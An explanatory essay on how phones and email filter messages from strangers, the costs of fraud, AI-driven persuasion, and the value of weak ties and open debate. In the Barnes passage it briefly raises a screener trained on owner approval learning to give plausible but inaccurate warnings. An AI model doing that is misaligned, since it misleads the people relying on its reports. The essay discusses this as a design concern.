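# Filtering Persuasion Before It Arrives, and What It Costs in Contact with Strangers

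## How messages are screened before people see them

Message screening means judging calls, texts and emails before they reach the recipient, then delivering some and blocking or delaying others. Secretaries and receptionists did this long before computers existed. Software now does most of it, and some programs talk to the caller.

When someone calls an iPhone that has Apple's Call Screening turned on and no record of the number, the phone stays silent while an automated voice asks for the caller's name and reason for calling. The message ends with "I'll see if this person is available," according to *Finally, your iPhone will handle spam calls for you*, by the security company Moonlock. For example, a courier who cannot find a flat might ring the customer from a work mobile and tell the automated voice that there is a parcel at the gate. The phone then rings and shows the customer a transcript,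 and the customer can answer, ignore the call or send a short written reply. If the courier hangs up on hearing a machine, the customer may never learn what the call was about.

A screener is any person, device or program that judges a message or call before the recipient gets it. An AI screener uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. A stranger is a sender who has had no earlier contact with the recipient, like the courier. The gatekeeper is whoever sets or runs the screener and so decides who gets through. Here the customer chose the setting and Apple built it, but the gatekeeper can also be an employer, a phone company or an adult daughter.

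### Identifying, judging, acting

Any screener has to work out who is sending, judge what the message contains, and then do something with it.

The simplest way to identify a sender is to consult a list. An allowlist names senders who always get through, and a blocklist names senders who never do. Google's Call Screen, the Pixel equivalent of Apple's feature, treats the owner's contacts as an allowlist, so saving a number exempts it from screening. Lists fail when a caller fakes the number, which is why some screeners also use sender authentication, technical proof of which number, domain or person a message comes from. One recent version checks only identity. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* that Android phones can now check with a participating bank's app whether the bank really started an incoming call. If a caller who claims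 to represent the bank fails the check, the phone ends the call and alerts the owner.

Content is easier to judge in emails than in calls. An email arrives with its full text, which a filter can read without time pressure. An incoming call provides little more than a number, so a call screener must either guess from the number or get the caller to speak. The questions put to the courier give the screener some content to judge.

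The screener then acts on the message, and this is the step where screeners differ most in how much they leave to the recipient. A screener can deliver the message untouched or with a label such as "suspected scam". It can hold the message in a side folder, which the recipient may not check. It can question the sender first. It can summarise the message, so that the recipient reads the summary and perhaps never the original. Or it can discard the message, which gives the recipient no part in the decision.

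### Three older kinds of screening

Mail providers began filtering spam, bulk mail that nobody asked for, in the 1990s. Early filters relied on blocklists and rules about telltale words. Later ones were trained on mail that users had marked as junk, to estimate the chance that a new message was junk. Most filters move what they catch to a junk folder, but providers also reject a good deal of mail outright, which never appears in any folder.

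Scam-call blocking works with less information. Phone companies and call-blocking apps score numbers by complaints and calling patterns, such as thousands of very short calls in an hour, then block calls from suspicious numbers or show a warning on the screen. In some countries, networks also authenticate calls by having the company where a call starts vouch for its number.

Protecting older people from fraud depends more on other people than on devices. A bank may delay an unusual transfer and call a relative whom the customer named in advance. A son may handle his mother's mail, or give her a phone that accepts calls only from approved numbers. Some of these checks happen only when the money is about to leave the account. Of all kinds of screening, this is the one where the gatekeeper is most often someone other than the recipient, so it most readily raises the question of paternalism,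 or overriding a person's choice for their own good.

### AI screeners in late 2026

Apple introduced Call Screening in 2025 with iOS 26, that year's iPhone operating system. According to 9to5Mac, the owner picks one of three settings for calls from unsaved numbers. "Never" lets them ring, "Silence" sends them to voicemail, and "Ask Reason for Calling", which the courier met, collects an answer and leaves the owner to judge it. Apple's Messages app goes further by moving suspected spam to a separate folder and disabling any links in it, with all the sorting done on the phone (Apple, 2025). Owners can also have texts from all unknown senders go to a separate folder, which has set off a political dispute in the United States. *Your iPhone will soon call your scammer's bluff* (Chawake, 2026) describes a further feature for iOS 27, Trust Insights, which flags suspicious behaviour during calls,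 texts and payments.

Google's Call Screen answers calls and decides whether to put them through, according to the help page *Screen your calls before you answer them*. The phone's owner chooses which calls to screen: spam, possibly faked numbers, and first-time callers. An automated assistant asks who is calling and why, then classifies the reply. If it classifies the call as spam, the phone hangs up; otherwise the phone rings and shows what the caller said. Automatic screening is available only in the United States, but Pixel owners in ten countries can start screening manually when a call comes in.

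Until recently, Call Screen had little information to use when a caller gave a vague answer. In December 2026 Google added Gemini Nano, a language model small enough to run on the phone, for Pixel 11 and newer phones in the United States. Sharma (2026), in *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates*, reports that the assistant can now ask vague callers follow-up questions while the phone's owner reads a live transcript. This should help honest people who are bad at explaining themselves to machines, although Google has given no figures for it. Sholtz (2026) notes in *These Android Phones Have Built-In Spam Call Protection That Actually Works* that Samsung's recent phones also have AI call screening.

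Google's scam alerts cover more of the conversation. Fake call detection looks for callers who impersonate someone in the phone owner's contacts, and according to Sharma it has flagged more than a million suspected fakes since June. Nobody has published how many of those calls were genuine, so the number doesn't measure accuracy. During a call with an unknown contact, Android also blocks the owner from changing certain security settings, because scammers talk their victims into changing them. For texts, an "Enhanced protection" mode in Google Messages sends conversations with unknown senders to a larger model in Google's data centres, which assesses the context for signs that the sender intends a scam.

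Gmail's AI Inbox works differently, by directing the reader's attention. It is a separate view that briefs the user on tasks and topics drawn from their mail. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* lists signals that Gmail uses to identify important people: whom the user emails often, who is in the contacts list, and what relationships the model can infer from the text of messages. A stranger is not someone the user emails often, and is seldom in the contacts list. A stranger's email may still surface as a task, since the briefing also covers things like bills and appointments, but an email that the briefing leaves out may go unread even though nobody blocked it. *Google takes first steps toward an AI product* (Munis, 2026) put Gmail's users at more than three billion when Google began testing AI Inbox in January. *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* (Mehta,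 2026) reported that by October AI Inbox had reached paid work accounts and personal accounts with an AI subscription, but only in English and in the United States.

Personal agents, AI systems that keep working for one person across many applications, may take screening furthest. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) surveys the current ones. Meta's Muse asks permission before it sends a message or buys something, and OpenAI's dots bring decisions that need human judgement back to the user. Both mostly act outward, on tasks their owners set. A third agent, Cue, is designed to have its own phone, email address and wallet, so it could be the first thing a stranger reaches. Wu and colleagues expect agents to deal more and more with other people's agents, for instance to settle a meeting time, and to check with their owners when no time suits both people. Neither person would then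 need to see the other's original message.

### What runs unless someone turns it off

Press coverage is unclear about which features are on by default. Moonlock's title suggests that an iPhone handles spam calls by itself, but Apple writes that users "can enable" Call Screening, and in December 2026 Australian Apple News' *Stop scam calls on your iPhone without missing important unknown callers* still explained how to set it up. Mehta's article covers two Gmail features together, but its statement that one is on by default for organisations applies to Gmail Live, a voice assistant, not AI Inbox. Google (2026) states explicitly that summaries of long email threads are on by default and that users and administrators can switch them off.

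| Feature | What it does | Default | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Call Screening | Asks unknown callers for a name and reason | Off | Apple |
| Apple folder for unknown senders | Moves their texts out of the main list | Off | Apple |
| Apple spam filter in Messages | Moves suspected junk to a folder, disables links | On | Apple |
| Google Call Screen, automatic | Questions callers, hangs up on suspected spam | Off | Google |
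| Google Messages Enhanced protection | Checks conversations with unknown senders for scams | Off | Pogorelec |
| Gmail thread summaries | Puts an AI summary above long threads | On | Google |

The features that are on by default sort or summarise messages, while those that question a stranger or hang up need the owner's consent. Owners cannot always choose features separately, though. Ellis (2026), in *How to turn off Gemini in Gmail*, found that turning off the summaries also stops Gmail from sorting mail into Primary, Social and Promotions tabs, a much older feature that many people rely on. Sometimes the person who consents is not the one who receives the calls. Google's Advanced Protection is a single switch that tightens security across an Android phone, including its calling and messaging apps, and Lee and Farafonova (2026), in *New advanced security and scam protection features for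 Android*, announced that organisations can now turn it on by policy for the devices they manage.

### Two kinds of error and a rule for blocking

A screener can let a harmful message through (a missed threat, or false negative), or it can stop or hide a message the recipient would have wanted (a wrongly blocked message, or false positive). Google says on its help page that Call Screen cannot detect every spam call and will not always understand what a caller said. Undetected spam calls are missed threats, while misunderstanding a caller can cause either error.

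Wrongly blocked messages are harder to notice than scams that get through, because a fraud victim usually discovers that the money has gone, while a person who never hears of a call doesn't know to complain. One iPhone owner described the problem on Apple's developer forum, in a post headed *PSA*. With Call Screening set to ask for a reason, the phone in many cases showed no missed-call notice after genuine callers tried to get through. These were one person's tests, partly on a trial version of the software, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often.

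Turning a screener up reduces missed threats and adds wrongly blocked messages. Where to stop depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that a message is harmful, L the loss if a harmful message gets through, and V the value lost if the screener stops a wanted one. Delivering the message has an expected cost of p × L. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × V, because the recipient loses something only if the message was honest. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

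p × L > (1 − p) × V, which rearranges to p > V / (V + L).

The right-hand side is the blocking threshold, the estimated probability of harm above which the screener stops a message.

If a successful scam costs the recipient $900 and a lost honest call costs $100, the threshold for blocking a call is a scam probability of 100 / (100 + 900), or 0.10. Among calls exactly at that threshold, the screener blocks nine honest callers for each scammer, and the nine lost calls cost $900, the same as the one scam. Calls well above the threshold are more likely to be scams, so the screener blocks fewer than nine honest callers per scammer overall. But a screener that follows the rule correctly will still block callers who are probably honest.

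At the margin, the number of honest messages stopped per harmful one is L / V, which varies widely with the recipient's circumstances. A plumber who gets most jobs from unknown numbers might lose $300 with each missed call, which raises the threshold to 0.25 and lowers the ratio to three to one. For a retired person with large savings and few unexpected callers, L is much bigger and V may be smaller, so the rule is to block on slight suspicion, and no single factory setting suits both people.

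The threshold also depends on what the screener does with a suspect message. If the screener holds it in a folder that the recipient checks now and then, an honest message may lose only $20 of its value, and the threshold for holding drops to about 0.02. Questioning the caller can be better still. Suppose asking costs $9 per call, counting the delay and the honest callers who give up, and the answer always reveals the truth. At p = 0.10, delivering and blocking each cost $90 on average, against $9 for asking, and asking is the cheapest of the three for any p between 0.01 and 0.91. This partly explains why Apple and Google both chose to question callers. In practice, asking prevents less of the loss, because a practised fraudster can give a plausible name and reason.

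The rule also makes two assumptions. The first is that estimates of p are right on average, so that about one in ten calls rated at 0.10 is a scam. A screener that overrates the danger of unfamiliar accents or clumsy phrasing will block too much even if the threshold is set perfectly. The second is that only the recipient's losses count, since V leaves out losses to anyone else, such as the courier who has to drive the parcel back to the depot.

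## The case for filtering: people cannot inspect every message themselves

People who favour filtering argue that nobody has enough attention to check the sender, motive and truth of every call, text and email, and that anyone who tries will eventually misjudge one. They think software should examine messages before the recipient does. They need not think people are gullible to hold this view. American fraud records suggest that older people recognise most of the scams they report, but that the few who are deceived can lose a great deal.

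### What fraud costs

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 2025 losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. People aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion of that. Their losses rose 59% in a year and averaged $38,500 each, according to HousingWire.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, also counts reported fraud losses. Its 2025 totals were about $16 billion for all ages and just over $3 billion for people aged 60 and over, up from about $600 million for that older group in 2020 (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). The FTC's figure for older people is lower than the FBI's partly because fewer than half of the fraud reports it receives include an age. It also leaves FBI complaints out of its age breakdowns because the two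 agencies record ages in different bands. Its all-ages total does include some FBI complaints, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice.

Most older people who report a fraud have lost nothing to it. They filed about 470,000 of the 2025 reports that gave an age, and about 123,000 of those mentioned a loss. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) found that in 2024 older adults also reported losing money at a lower rate than younger ones. But a small number of cases account for most of the money lost. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026) reports that losses above $100,000 made up 6% of older adults' loss reports in 2025 and 70% of the dollars. Older adults filed 1,136 such reports in 2020 and 6,769 in 2025 (Inland News Today, *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025*, 2026). A woman who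 has hung up on a hundred fraudsters can still lose her retirement savings to the next one, so a second check is worth having even if it rarely catches anything she would have missed.

Fraudsters also work to prevent careful inspection. FTC staff phone older people who have lost money to callers posing as the FTC. The agency says these victims often told staff that threats of legal action had made them act before they could think it over or ask anyone. General advice to be careful does little for someone under that pressure. A screener that stops or interrupts the call doesn't rely on the victim staying calm.

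### The gap between reported and estimated losses

Most victims don't report fraud to any official body. Rijo reports that the FTC estimates fraud cost older adults between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025, including unreported losses. The agency's published method for its 2024 figures explains why the top of that range is about nine times the bottom.

The FTC began with a study that matched customer records from nine of its court cases against complaints. The study found that 2.0% of victims had complained in cases with an average loss under $1,000, and 6.7% had in cases with a higher average. Dividing reported losses by those rates gives the high estimate. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, so the study gives no complaint rate for losses that large. For the low estimate, the FTC assumed that victims reported all of them.

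| Loss per victim, all ages, 2024 | Reported | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $0.15 billion | $7.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $0.79 billion | $11.8 billion | $11.8 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | $176 billion | $11.8 billion |
| Total | $12.7 billion | $196 billion | $31.3 billion |

The two estimates differ only because of the bottom bracket. Shame probably keeps some people who lose $10,000 from reporting it, but a reporting rate of one in fifteen seems implausibly low, so the truth is probably somewhere between. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, puts American losses to online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148.2 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That figure builds on FBI data and is about seven times the reported total, so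 it too depends on an assumption about how many victims don't report their losses. Even the lowest estimates are large enough to make a serious case for prevention.

How much of this a screener could prevent depends on where the fraud begins. In 2024 older adults lost more in total to frauds that started on social media than to those that started any other way. The median loss was higher for frauds that started with a phone call ($2,210, against $650 for social media), and people aged 80 and over also lost the most in total to calls. A call screener therefore suits the oldest people best. It does much less against investment fraud, the costliest kind. According to the FBI, investment scammers typically make contact by text, social media, advertisement or dating app, then move the conversation to a messaging service. The victim may have exchanged messages with the scammer daily for months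 before sending money, so a filter that checks only strangers would let through the messages that persuade the victim to send it. Impersonation is a more promising target, because sender authentication can expose it on first contact. People of all ages reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025 (FTC, 2026).

### How AI changes the fraudster's sums

Bulk scams have always been cheap, but tailored scams, in which someone studies a target, writes to suit them and keeps up the conversation, used to be expensive. Let c be the cost of one tailored attempt, q the chance that it works, and S the sum the fraudster can take. A target is worth pursuing only if q × S > c, or equivalently S > c / q. Suppose the work takes $50 of human labour and one attempt in a hundred succeeds. Then only people with more than $5,000 to lose are worth targeting. If a language model does the same work for 50 cents,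 the cut-off drops to $50, and nearly everyone has more than that to lose. These figures are invented, but any large fall in c makes it profitable to target people whom fraudsters used to ignore.

There is some evidence that automated tailoring works. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding et al., 2024) tested phishing emails, which try to get the reader to click a harmful link, on 101 volunteers. A language model looked up public information about each recipient and used it to write the email, without help from human experts. Of those who received its emails, 54% clicked, the same share as for emails written by experts, compared with 12% for generic phishing. The groups were small, and clicking a link is a much smaller step than transferring money.

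Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, argued in 2020 that propagandists and swindlers have always been limited because people learn to recognise old tricks. But an AI system that takes part in millions of conversations, he argued, can find out which approach works on which kind of person faster than the public can learn to resist it.

Official figures do not yet show AI behind most fraud. The FBI labelled 22,364 complaints in 2025 as AI-related, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of total losses. That is probably an undercount, because victims rarely know who or what wrote a message. Novak notes that the FTC's report has no data on AI.

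### What persuasion experiments have measured

The biggest experiments on AI persuasion are about politics. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 76,977 adults in Britain and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. They compared people who had talked with a persuasive model to control groups who had not. A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, moved opinions about 40% more than a short written message from the same model. Extra training for persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. The researchers estimated that a model with all the strongest settings would shift the average participant by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

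*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports smaller effects on support for political candidates, which is harder to change. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked with a model that argued for one of the two main candidates. The model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points.

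These results are limited evidence about fraud. The participants had agreed to take part, had no money at stake, and only had to change an answer on a survey. A fraudster has to hold the attention of someone who can hang up, then persuade them to act against their own interests. Averages are also the wrong measure, because a fraudster needs very few people to comply. The experiments may understate the danger in other ways, since no university would let researchers use tactics such as faking a daughter's voice or courting a widow for six months.

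Hackenburg and colleagues found that adapting the argument to the participant's personal details added less than one point, which is good reason to doubt that AI will soon find the perfect argument for each individual. But their political experiments did not test fraud, where personal details make a false identity believable, as when a caller knows which bank someone uses and what they bought last week.

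Better persuasion would also lower the threshold for blocking a call. The earlier worked example treated every scam call that got through as a success, though most fail. The FBI reports an average loss of $38,500 for an older victim, and a lost honest call is again valued at $100. If one scam call in a thousand succeeds, the expected loss from letting one through is $38.50, so the screener should block a call only if the probability that it is a scam exceeds 100 / 138.50, or about 0.72. If AI raised the success rate to one in a hundred, the expected loss would be $385 and the threshold would fall to about 0.21. Stricter blocking would then make sense even if the number of scam calls stayed the same. Nobody has good figures for the real success rate, so it is hard to say how strict a screener should be today.

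### Christiano's picture of a defended future

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, asked how anyone could avoid hostile content except by cutting off everyone outside a bubble of trusted people and AIs. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in 2021 by describing how people might live once AI-written manipulation was common.

In the future Christiano describes, people mostly ignore unsolicited messages from strangers. There are far more messages than today and human attention is worth more, so nobody publishes an email address and reads whatever arrives. Automated systems screen most messages first and explain the intended effect of each, so the recipient can skip the message or read it forewarned. If a message would lead the reader to a false belief, the best remedy is to explain the error. If it contains a threat, the system should help the reader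 stick to their chosen policy for dealing with threats.

The arrangement also places demands on senders. Most people who want a hearing have put down a deposit or accepted legal liability for harm, defined as what the recipient would judge harmful on reflection. Manipulators the screener misses still lose money if they are caught later, even if that happens only occasionally. Christiano regarded filtering as a smaller part of the defence than liability and judgements about who is good to talk to. The fraud record gives some support to that emphasis, but it also shows that liability can be hard to enforce. Much cryptocurrency investment fraud comes from criminal organisations in Southeast Asia, according to the FBI, and an American victim has little hope of suing them. A deposit would be easier to collect because it is paid in advance.

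Christiano compared protection from persuasion to physical safety. An attacker usually cannot force someone to see information, much as people today can usually avoid being shot at. People rarely deal with unregulated physical systems, yet few think they live in a protective bubble. Lifts, for example, are subject to inspection and liability rules. Christiano expected similar rules for messages and did not think they would isolate people.

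His second, less comforting comparison was with computer security. Some people and organisations protect their computers well but many do not, and he expected the same with messages. Those who were easiest to manipulate would, in a sense, stop influencing the future for a time, though he expected many to return later with help from states that still cared about their welfare. He thought the problem was not especially hard in principle but might be too hard for civilisation to cope with. Dai was more pessimistic and doubted that software could tell skilled manipulation from a sincere argument.

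### Filters that make listening safer

Filtering may make some open discussion possible. Dai predicted that AI would one day produce the most convincing case for any conclusion, tailored to any audience, so that nobody could join a debate without risking their values. Another blogger, Benquo, asked whether most people are already in that position. Without filters they trust, they might sensibly ignore clever arguments and ask only whether the speaker seems to be on their side. Kokotajlo thought this had been true to some extent for millennia. Someone with a reliable filter would have less reason to be guarded and could give an unfamiliar argument a fair hearing.

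The FTC's calls to fraud victims are a small example of what happens without such a screener. The FTC says its staff have trouble convincing people that they are genuine and that the earlier callers were not. The fraud has made victims distrust honest officials too. A reliable check on the caller's identity would help both victims and officials, while stricter blocking could not help both.

Kokotajlo called his essay speculation, and expected persuasion tools to improve gradually while defences improved too. The argument about openness also depends on how people use the safety a filter gives them. They might listen to more strangers or just enjoy the quiet. Comparing how many unknown callers people speak to before and after they turn on call screening would help settle this.

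In 2021 Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation group METR, proposed defences against persuasive AI that mostly concern how developers build the models. She wanted AI systems in general to be more truthful and less manipulative, and thought that protection against manipulative systems would probably require progress in alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. In particular, she wanted developers to close the gap between how easily they can train a model to persuade and how easily they can train one to explain things correctly. Persuasion is easier to train because ordinary people can report whether a model persuaded them, whereas experts have to check whether an explanation is correct. A screener that tells its owner what a message is meant to do has to be trained to explain correctly. If it were trained only on its owner's approval, it could learn to give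 warnings that sound right whether or not they are.

Barnes also doubted that strangers would be the main danger. She argued that evolution should have left people hard to manipulate in short encounters with those they have no reason to trust. She worried more about AI companions and assistants that people talk to for months. In one of her scenarios, an assistant helps reliably with everyday matters, earns its owner's trust, and ends up filtering most of the news they see.

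## The case for staying reachable: what strangers bring

Critics of strict filtering accept that fraud is harmful, but they object that isolation is harmful too. Someone who hears only from known senders will miss some job offers, friendships and corrections they would have welcomed. The critics add that a society thinks less well when most people live this way, and that no single recipient has much reason to take that harm into account.

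### Jobs and news from weak ties

The best-known argument for the value of distant contacts is in the sociologist Granovetter's *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973). He measured the strength of a tie by how much time two people spend together, how strongly they feel about each other, how much they confide in each other, and the favours they exchange. A weak tie is roughly an acquaintance.

Suppose Ann has two close friends, Ben and Carol. They will probably meet, because Ann spends a lot of time with both, and they will probably get on, because close friends tend to be alike. Granovetter simplified this by assuming that two close friends of the same person always know each other. News can then travel between Ann and Ben through Carol, so their friendship is never the only route between them. Granovetter called a tie that is the only route between two groups a bridge. A bridge must therefore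 be a weak tie, unless neither person has any other close friend, which is unlikely. Ann's close friends mostly know what she already knows, and news from elsewhere reaches her through acquaintances.

Granovetter tested the idea on professional, technical and managerial workers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Of 54 who had found the job through a contact, only nine had been seeing that person at least twice a week, 30 less often than that but more than once a year, and 15 once a year or less. A colleague, Donald Light, pointed out that most of anyone's ties are weak, so most tips would come through weak ties even if all ties were equally useful. Granovetter admitted that he could not settle the point because he had no data on people's full circles of acquaintances.

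The job changers' contacts were seldom strangers. Many were former workmates or old college friends, whom an allowlist would let through only if the owner had remembered to include them. Some job changers had forgotten that the contact existed until a chance meeting or a mutual friend revived the tie. If a former colleague calls from a number the owner never saved, the phone cannot distinguish the call from a stranger's.

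Rajkumar and colleagues reported a much larger test in *Science* in 2022. In experiments between 2015 and 2019, the professional network LinkedIn randomly varied the new connections it suggested to more than 20 million members. Some were offered more people with whom they shared few connections, and others more people with whom they shared many. Members still chose whom to add, but the random variation let the researchers separate the effect of a new tie from the ambition or sociability of the person who made it. They counted a job as coming through a tie when two members had been connected for at least a year before one joined a company where the other had already worked for at least a year.

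Simple correlations in the data favoured strong ties, as earlier studies of Facebook had, but the experimental results favoured weaker ones. The chance of a job move rose with the number of mutual connections up to about ten and then fell, so moderately weak ties helped most. When the researchers measured strength by how often two people exchanged messages, the weakest ties helped most. This is far better evidence than 54 interviews, although nothing in the data shows that the contact passed on a tip or a recommendation, and two of the five researchers were current or former LinkedIn employees.

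A new connection who shared no contacts with the member helped them less than one who shared several, so a screener that let through friends of friends might keep much of the benefit. However, *The not so forbidden triad*, a critique of Granovetter's assumptions, cites a 2023 review by Kim and Fernandez which suggests that weak ties are often not bridges, and may be less useful than strong ties even when they are.

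Any one new LinkedIn tie had well under a 1% chance of leading to a job, so most of the value of hearing from strangers probably comes from a few messages. This makes it hard to estimate how much is lost when an honest call is blocked. In the first worked example, that loss was $100, which gave a blocking threshold of 0.10. If one honest unknown caller in a hundred brought an offer worth $20,000, the loss would rise to $300 and the threshold to 0.25. If only one in ten thousand did, the loss would rise by $2 and the threshold would hardly change. The argument from jobs is therefore much stronger for someone looking for work than for someone who has retired.

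### Company

Retired people may have more to gain from conversation. In experiments on Chicago trains and buses, published in 2014, the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder asked some commuters to connect with a stranger, some to sit in solitude and some to do what they normally did. Those who connected reported the most pleasant journeys. Other commuters, who only predicted how each journey would feel, expected connecting to be the least pleasant. They also thought that about 40% of strangers would be willing to talk, but everyone the participants approached did, according to Chicago Booth's *Nicholas Epley Partners With BBC to Replicate Groundbreaking Study*.

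Schroeder, Lyons and Epley, in *Hello, stranger?*, repeated the experiment with 383 commuters in and around London and got a more modest result. Each person predicted how their journey would compare with a normal one, on a scale from −3 to 3, and rated it afterwards.

| Instruction | Average prediction | Average rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Talk to a stranger | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Sit alone | 0.40 | 0.35 |
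| Do as usual | 0.19 | 0.41 |

Talking again scored highest, but this time the commuters had expected it to. They underestimated its score by 0.16 of a point, less than they underestimated that of an ordinary journey. Yet only 14% of them regularly talked to other passengers, perhaps because they dreaded starting a conversation more than having one. In a second experiment, with 148 commuters, people who imagined successfully having a conversation predicted a score of 1.00, while people who imagined trying to have one predicted 0.48. Schroeder and colleagues also describe workshops and week-long field experiments by Gillian Sandstrom and Erica Boothby, in which people consistently underestimated how much they would like a stranger, how much they would enjoy the conversation and how well they would manage it.

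If honest people already expect a rebuff, an automated voice demanding their reason for calling may deter more of them than it deters fraudsters, who are used to refusal. *The Nudge Effect of “Happy to Chat” Badges* is about a badge that signals the opposite, that the wearer is open to conversation. Nobody appears to have tested whether a friendlier greeting from a call screener would change who stays on the line.

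Unlike a commuter who gives up their own time to chat with one person, someone who sends cold messages can send thousands at almost no cost, cannot see whether the recipient is busy, and usually wants something. Most participants in these studies also started the conversation, whereas a screener protects the person being contacted. In one laboratory experiment by Epley and Schroeder, people in a waiting room enjoyed being talked to as much as others enjoyed doing the talking, but those talkers were following a researcher's instructions and had nothing to sell.

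The Psychologist, a British magazine, noted that the Chicago studies involved one-off conversations, and that regular commuters may keep quiet for fear of getting stuck with the same person every day. Epley said that strangers on a train may not bring the lasting benefits of friends, according to Chicago Booth's *Mom was wrong*. The experiments give people a good reason to talk to strangers on trains but only a weak reason to answer calls from unknown numbers. Lonely people may value even a wrong number, but they are also attractive targets for fraud.

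### Hearing the other side

The second argument concerns opinions. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people can correct their mistakes, but only through experience and discussion. A silenced opinion may be true, or may contain the part of the truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if it is wholly false, people who never have to answer it forget why they believe the opposite. On this view, being persuaded by a stranger is often a benefit, but the listener cannot tell in advance when it will be, because people who are wrong think they are right.

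Mill also thought that people needed to hear opposing views from those who believed them and would defend them in earnest, not only from their own teachers, in the teachers' words and with refutations attached. This poses a problem for Christiano's proposal that a screener should explain what a message is meant to do before the screener's owner reads it, because such a screener would resemble those teachers. The owner could still open the original, but many people would presumably stop at the explanation, especially if it told them that the sender was trying to change their mind.

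A defender of filtering can answer that Mill wrote against governments and intolerant majorities, and never held that anyone must read every pamphlet. His argument also assumes that listeners are free to weigh what they hear, and a widow is not free to do so when a caller threatens her with arrest unless she pays within the hour. Mill accepted similar limits himself. He would have let a newspaper print that corn dealers starve the poor, but not let a speaker say so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Blocking fraud is easy to reconcile with *On Liberty*, but a screener that learns from its owner's deletions may come to treat scams and letters from political opponents alike if the owner deletes both.

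The US Supreme Court weighed the same interests in a case about door-to-door callers, *Martin v. Struthers* (1943). The city of Struthers, Ohio, had made it an offence to ring a doorbell to hand over a leaflet, because many residents worked night shifts and slept by day, and burglars sometimes posed as canvassers. Thelma Martin, a Jehovah's Witness, had gone from house to house with leaflets for a religious meeting. The Court struck down the ban by five votes to four. Justice Hugo Black accepted that callers could be a nuisance or a danger, but objected that the city had substituted its own judgement for each householder's. The ban punished Martin even if the person who opened the door was pleased to see her. He added that visiting people at home was essential to the "poorly financed causes of little people".

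Both sides can use this decision. It keeps officials from blocking unwelcome opinions, but it also leaves every householder free to turn callers away, and Black suggested a city could punish anyone who ignored a sign asking not to be disturbed. A screener the recipient has chosen works much like that sign, while one imposed by a phone company or a relative is closer to the city's ban. When the case was decided, each visit also took the caller several minutes, which limited how many homes one person could reach. Black thought the law could easily control the dangers of such visits, which is much less true of automated calls from abroad.

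### Closed communities that last

Mill's argument is about what a listener loses, while a third argument is about what happens to a whole society when many groups stop listening at once. In 2025 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, described a scenario of this kind in which the disasters that people in his field discuss most do not happen. In his scenario, neither AI systems nor a small group of humans seizes power, the wealth that AI creates is shared widely enough that nobody has to work, and governments let people decide how much of the outside world their AI lets in.

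Contact with outsiders then becomes more dangerous, because AI produces addictive media and new social movements faster than people can adjust, and tailored manipulation, like tailored fraud, becomes cheap enough to aim at anyone.

Isolation becomes easier over the same period. A strict religious family today has to vet every book and find like-minded teachers, and its children may struggle to find work without mainstream qualifications and contacts. An AI system could write thousands of absorbing novels that fit the family's values, teach calculus without mentioning evolution, and read every message the children receive. If nobody needs a job, the economic penalty disappears too. Shlegeris added that medicine might stop people dying of old age. The elders who set a church's rules in 2025 could then still be enforcing them in 3025.

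He gave the example of a pastor who asks an AI system what it will do to his congregation's faith. The system answers that only members who use AI to defend their beliefs will keep them, and it recommends content filters, lessons and monitoring. Some families follow the advice and stay closed off for a very long time. Nobody deceives or coerces the parents, and each step looks sensible to them because the outside world really has become dangerous.

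The scenario depends on what people want when their beliefs conflict with their methods of forming beliefs. Many of Shlegeris's friends expected people to prefer whatever they would believe after careful reflection. He thought most would keep the belief and change the AI. One commenter replied that no company would sell a chatbot that stopped its customers from ever talking to an honest one, so most people would eventually talk to one that could help them reconsider. Shlegeris answered that parents would reasonably want an AI to watch over their children's conversations with any other chatbot, whether it was honest or was after their money. A community that protects itself this way keeps out honest chatbots along with the exploitative ones.

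Shlegeris said he was not confident that events would go this way. The thousand-year version needs both very long lives and an economy without work. Without both, children would still grow up, leave home and meet other people. A milder version, in which communities stay closed for a few decades, needs little more than cheap and effective filtering.

### Groups that cannot share what they learn

Even if closed groups continue to think well, they might still fail everyone else. In *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021), Christiano distinguished deliberation (working out what we want, learning about the world and settling disagreements) from competition (activities such as making money, campaigning and fighting wars). He hoped that AI systems could one day compete on people's behalf while people deliberated in safety. Persuasion makes the two hard to separate, because when Alice talks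 with Bob to learn from him, he also gets a chance to manipulate her. They could think separately and meet again later, but they could not really learn from each other in the meantime, and each might return suspecting that the other had turned hostile.

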